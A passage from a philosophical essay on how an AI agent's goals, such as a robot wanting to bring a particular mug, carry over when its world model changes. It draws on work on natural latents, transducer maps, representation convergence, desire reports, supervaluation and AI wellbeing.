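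The diamond maximiser has a notional want, since any diamond will do. The agent only needs to recognise a kind of thing to carry this want over to a new model. Ann's robot must also carry over which mug it wants, and it could not learn that from even a perfect translation of "mug".

John Wentworth describes a more general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. A latent variable is a part of a model that helps explain observations but is not itself directly observed. Most of what people value, such as trees or the happiness of others, is a latent variable in their models of the world. They want other people to be happy, not just to look happy. An AI that wants to help must therefore find what corresponds to these variables in the world or in its own model. It may predict badly if it uses their model, but some of their variables may have no meaning in its own, as when someone values the happiness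 of ghosts.

Wentworth concludes that it makes no sense to talk of values "actually being satisfied" outside the model. That seems too strong for trees and mugs. On an externalist view, a variable can refer to something because of its causal history, and that thing does not disappear when we describe the world with another model. Ann's mug was on the counter whether or not the robot's program divided the counter into mugs. Wentworth himself allows that an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern we call a tree. A want about ghosts is different from a want whose object is hard to translate, because ghosts don't exist and so the want has no object.

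Wentworth also argues that behaviour may not reveal these values. People can care about the happiness of someone their choices will never affect, and no record of those choices would show that they care.

### Concepts that carry over between models

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. Suppose the old and new programs give the same probabilities for two observations, such as two photographs of the kitchen. Suppose also that each program has a latent variable that accounts for everything the photographs have in common, so that once we know its value, one photograph gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this second condition mediation.

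The old variable is then certain to be a function of the new one, whatever the new one is, if and only if it meets a second condition, redundancy. This requires that either photograph alone be enough to work out the old variable's value. The proof is short:

- If both photographs reveal the value, it is something they have in common. The new variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must fix that value too.
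- Conversely, the new variable might just be a complete record of the first photograph, or of the second, since either record meets the mediation condition. The old variable can be a function of both records only if each photograph alone reveals its value.

The bias of a die comes close to meeting both conditions. If we roll it 1,000 times, the first 500 and last 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and once we know the bias, one half gives no further information about the other. If the conditions fail slightly, the guarantee weakens only slightly. In an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

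The colour and shape of the mugs may well meet these conditions, but the identity of mug A does not, because neither photograph shows which mug is A. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the one variable that matters to Ann. This would change if both photographs showed a chip in A's rim, but the robot could then use the chip as a stable description. The guarantee seems to be available mostly when the robot already has such a description and so needs the guarantee least.

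The assumption that both models make the same predictions is also awkward, since people usually replace a model because another predicts better. But the models only have to agree about the two observations in question. Atomic and nuclear physics, for example, make nearly the same predictions about photographs of a kitchen, though a new vision program might make different predictions about them than the old one did.

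Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, allows the predictions to differ slightly. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and gives out observations with certain probabilities, much like de Blanc's models. If one transducer is a wasteful version of another, for example because it uses four states where two would do, we can map it onto the simpler one by merging states. Cifuentes proves that some simple patterns of observations have several implementations with no good map between them, even an approximate one. Two models can therefore make all the same predictions and have quite different structures. This doesn't directly refute de Blanc, whose maps may divide one state among several.

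Cifuentes gets better results for two restricted classes. In linear transducers, the states are vectors and each step is a linear operation. If two linear transducers are as small as possible and make similar enough predictions, a map connects them with an error proportional to the difference in their predictions. With further assumptions, a similar result holds for predictive transducers, whose states hold no more information about the future than past actions and observations do. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks favour linear transducers, but knows of no experiment that has found one inside a modern model.

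The smallest predictive transducer merges any two histories that lead to the same predictions. If the robot will never observe any difference between delivering A and delivering B, this model has one state for carrying either mug. If Ann will complain when she gets the wrong mug, it has separate states for them. Two robots could therefore share the best possible predictive model of a kitchen that doesn't distinguish A from B.

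Experiments have not settled how similar the representations in different trained networks are. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that wider and deeper networks look more alike partly because of how researchers measure similarity. After correction for this, different models still represented the same inputs as close neighbours, but there was little evidence that their representations match as a whole. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction may have removed that evidence.

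The answer also depends on which differences we ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two models can match almost trivially on a small sample if any linear transformation may relate them. But if the match must preserve all distances, models of different sizes generally cannot match.

If two models agree about which concepts are neighbours, an engineer could use that agreement to find "mug" in a new model, since mugs would be close to cups in both, but not to find mug A. A shared representation of the scene also does not imply a shared goal. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they agreed mainly in how they process their input, not in the computation that leads from there to action. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones, with a similarity score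 of 0.864 against 0.612, so some of the agreement must come from their common architecture.

### What a true report can leave out

Comparing satisfaction conditions is harder if we have to read them off reports such as "the robot wants to bring mug A". Delia Graff Fara, in *Specifying Desires*, argues that a report can be true without specifying what would satisfy the desire. "Fiona wants to catch a fish" can be true even though a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal. Fara adds that taking account of how Fiona thinks of catching a fish does not help, although philosophers use that approach to explain why Lois Lane doesn't believe that Clark Kent can fly. The report leaves out which fish would satisfy Fiona, not just how she thinks of them.

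Some philosophers reply that the minnow would satisfy Fiona's desire, though it would leave her dissatisfied. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) therefore argue from what people are disposed to do rather than from intuitions about who gets what they want. In their example, Millie is eating a biscuit and says she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the house is spoiled, and she doesn't drink it.

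1. If Millie had a desire that drinking any milk at all would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would result in her drinking milk.
2. She is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk.
3. So she has no such desire.
4. But she does want to drink milk.
5. So "Millie wants to drink milk" is true, although not every way of drinking milk would satisfy her desire.

One could deny the fourth step and say that Millie has spoken loosely, like someone from just outside Paris who tells people in London that she lives in Paris. But that person would have to take her statement back if pressed, whereas Millie can say both that she wants milk and that she wants fresh milk. One could also deny the second step and say that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but that her wish not to be ill prevents her. To meet this objection, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Trina, who wants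 a tree planted today to block her view of a neighbour's plastic statue. The only trees available are bonsais. She would not mind if someone planted one, but she does nothing to get one, even though no competing desire is holding her back.

This seems a good argument, and it suggests how to fill the gaps in the robot's goal. To find out whether A in pieces would satisfy the goal, we could watch what the robot does after it drops A and only the pieces are available. If it sweeps them up and carries them to the table, the more specific goal probably includes them. If it stops, "the robot wants to bring mug A" can still be true, as Millie's report is.

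### When the object is unsettled

Millie's report leaves something out, but there is presumably a fact about which milk would satisfy her. By contrast, if it is indeterminate whether the robot wants A or B, there is no further fact about which one would satisfy it. Suppose that its file on "the mug" contains equal amounts of information from A and B, and that neither its history nor the functions of its parts favour one over the other. Then "it wants A" and "it wants B" are both admissible readings, meaning that each fits all the facts as well as any other reading.

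A natural rule is that an outcome satisfies the want only if it does so on every admissible reading, and fails to satisfy it only if it fails on every one. Philosophers use a similar rule, called supervaluation, for vague words such as "hill".

| What arrives | If it wants A | If it wants B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mugs | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Neither mug | not satisfied | not satisfied | not satisfied |
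| Only A | satisfied | not satisfied | unsettled |
| Only B | not satisfied | satisfied | unsettled |

This is different from wanting any mug, which A alone would satisfy, and from wanting both, because then A alone would definitely not be enough. Oddly, the rule makes it true that there is a particular mug the robot wants, since there is one on every reading, but we cannot truly say of any particular mug that the robot wants it.

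Even when it is unsettled which object a want is about, it can be settled what would satisfy it. For example, the same delivery still satisfies the want if we interpret the robot's codes with A and B swapped throughout.

It would be too generous to count a want as satisfied if it is satisfied on at least one reading, since the robot would then succeed with either mug, as if it had wanted any mug. Counting each mug as half a success, as de Blanc's averages do for the middle of the corridor, would treat indeterminacy as uncertainty about a fact. *Ontology identification* recommends against optimising such a mixture and would have the agent ask its programmers. It would be sensible for the robot to ask Ann too, but her answer might give it a new want and not reveal which mug it had wanted before.

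The rule faces an objection from Grant and Phillips-Brown's own principle. If the robot always stops after bringing one mug, whichever it is, we have some evidence that either mug would satisfy it and that it wanted any mug all along. The evidence is weak if the robot cannot tell the mugs apart. It would be stronger if the robot could use a recording that showed which mug it had brought and still didn't try to fetch the other.

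### Benefit and harm

Whether a machine's desires are satisfied may matter for its wellbeing, as well as for predicting what it will do. According to a popular theory of wellbeing, someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini combine this theory with the leading accounts of desire and argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing.

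Their main examples are language agents, which consist of a language model and a program that stores observations, goals and plans as text. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and used their answers in its plans. On most accounts of desire, it wanted the party, because its stored goal guided its behaviour in the right way. If getting what it wants is good for an agent, a successful party was good for this one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is uncertain but likely enough to call for great caution. They are more doubtful about language models on their own, which may not have stable enough desires, and about simpler machines such as self-driving cars, a group that probably includes Ann's robot.

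One objection is that only some desires matter to wellbeing. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might count as attracted to something when it pursues it by reasoning from its basic goals, and not through an abnormal process such as addiction. This separates planning from compulsion, but it probably doesn't capture attraction, since an agent could plan very carefully for a party that had no appeal for it. The thin sense of "want" that applies to the mug robot is clearly on the behavioural side of Heathwood's distinction.

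Others hold that nothing can be good or bad for a being that is not conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person's life can improve during dreamless sleep if their desires are satisfied. They also imagine a being that behaves like a human but has no experiences, and then give it a single, unchanging experience of a white field. This seems to make no difference to whether satisfying its desires is good for it. But a critic could accept that and say that the desires themselves must involve consciousness, and that the experience of a white field plays no part in the being's desires. The sleeper, moreover, was conscious when forming the desires.

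Another worry is that the argument also implies that fictional characters and companies have wellbeing, if they have goals in the same sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a system has no desires of its own if somebody else's thoughts about its behaviour explain everything it does, as a puppeteer's thoughts explain a puppet's movements. This is plausible for characters in a novel, but less clearly so for a company, because its employees may not be thinking about what the company as a whole is doing.

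If a language agent can benefit from getting what it wants, Fara's point shows that giving it what it says it wants may do it no good, just as handing Millie the spoiled milk would not have done her a favour. A different problem arises when nothing settles which object the agent wants. The party in Smallville does not raise this problem, because the agent presumably wanted a successful party and not one particular party. But suppose that a language agent controls Ann's robot and wants to keep "that mug", and that nothing settles whether this is A or B. On the desire theory, someone who smashes both mugs definitely harms the agent, because this frustrates its desire whichever mug it wanted to keep. If one visitor smashes A and another smashes B, it is settled that one of them has harmed the agent, but there is no fact about which.
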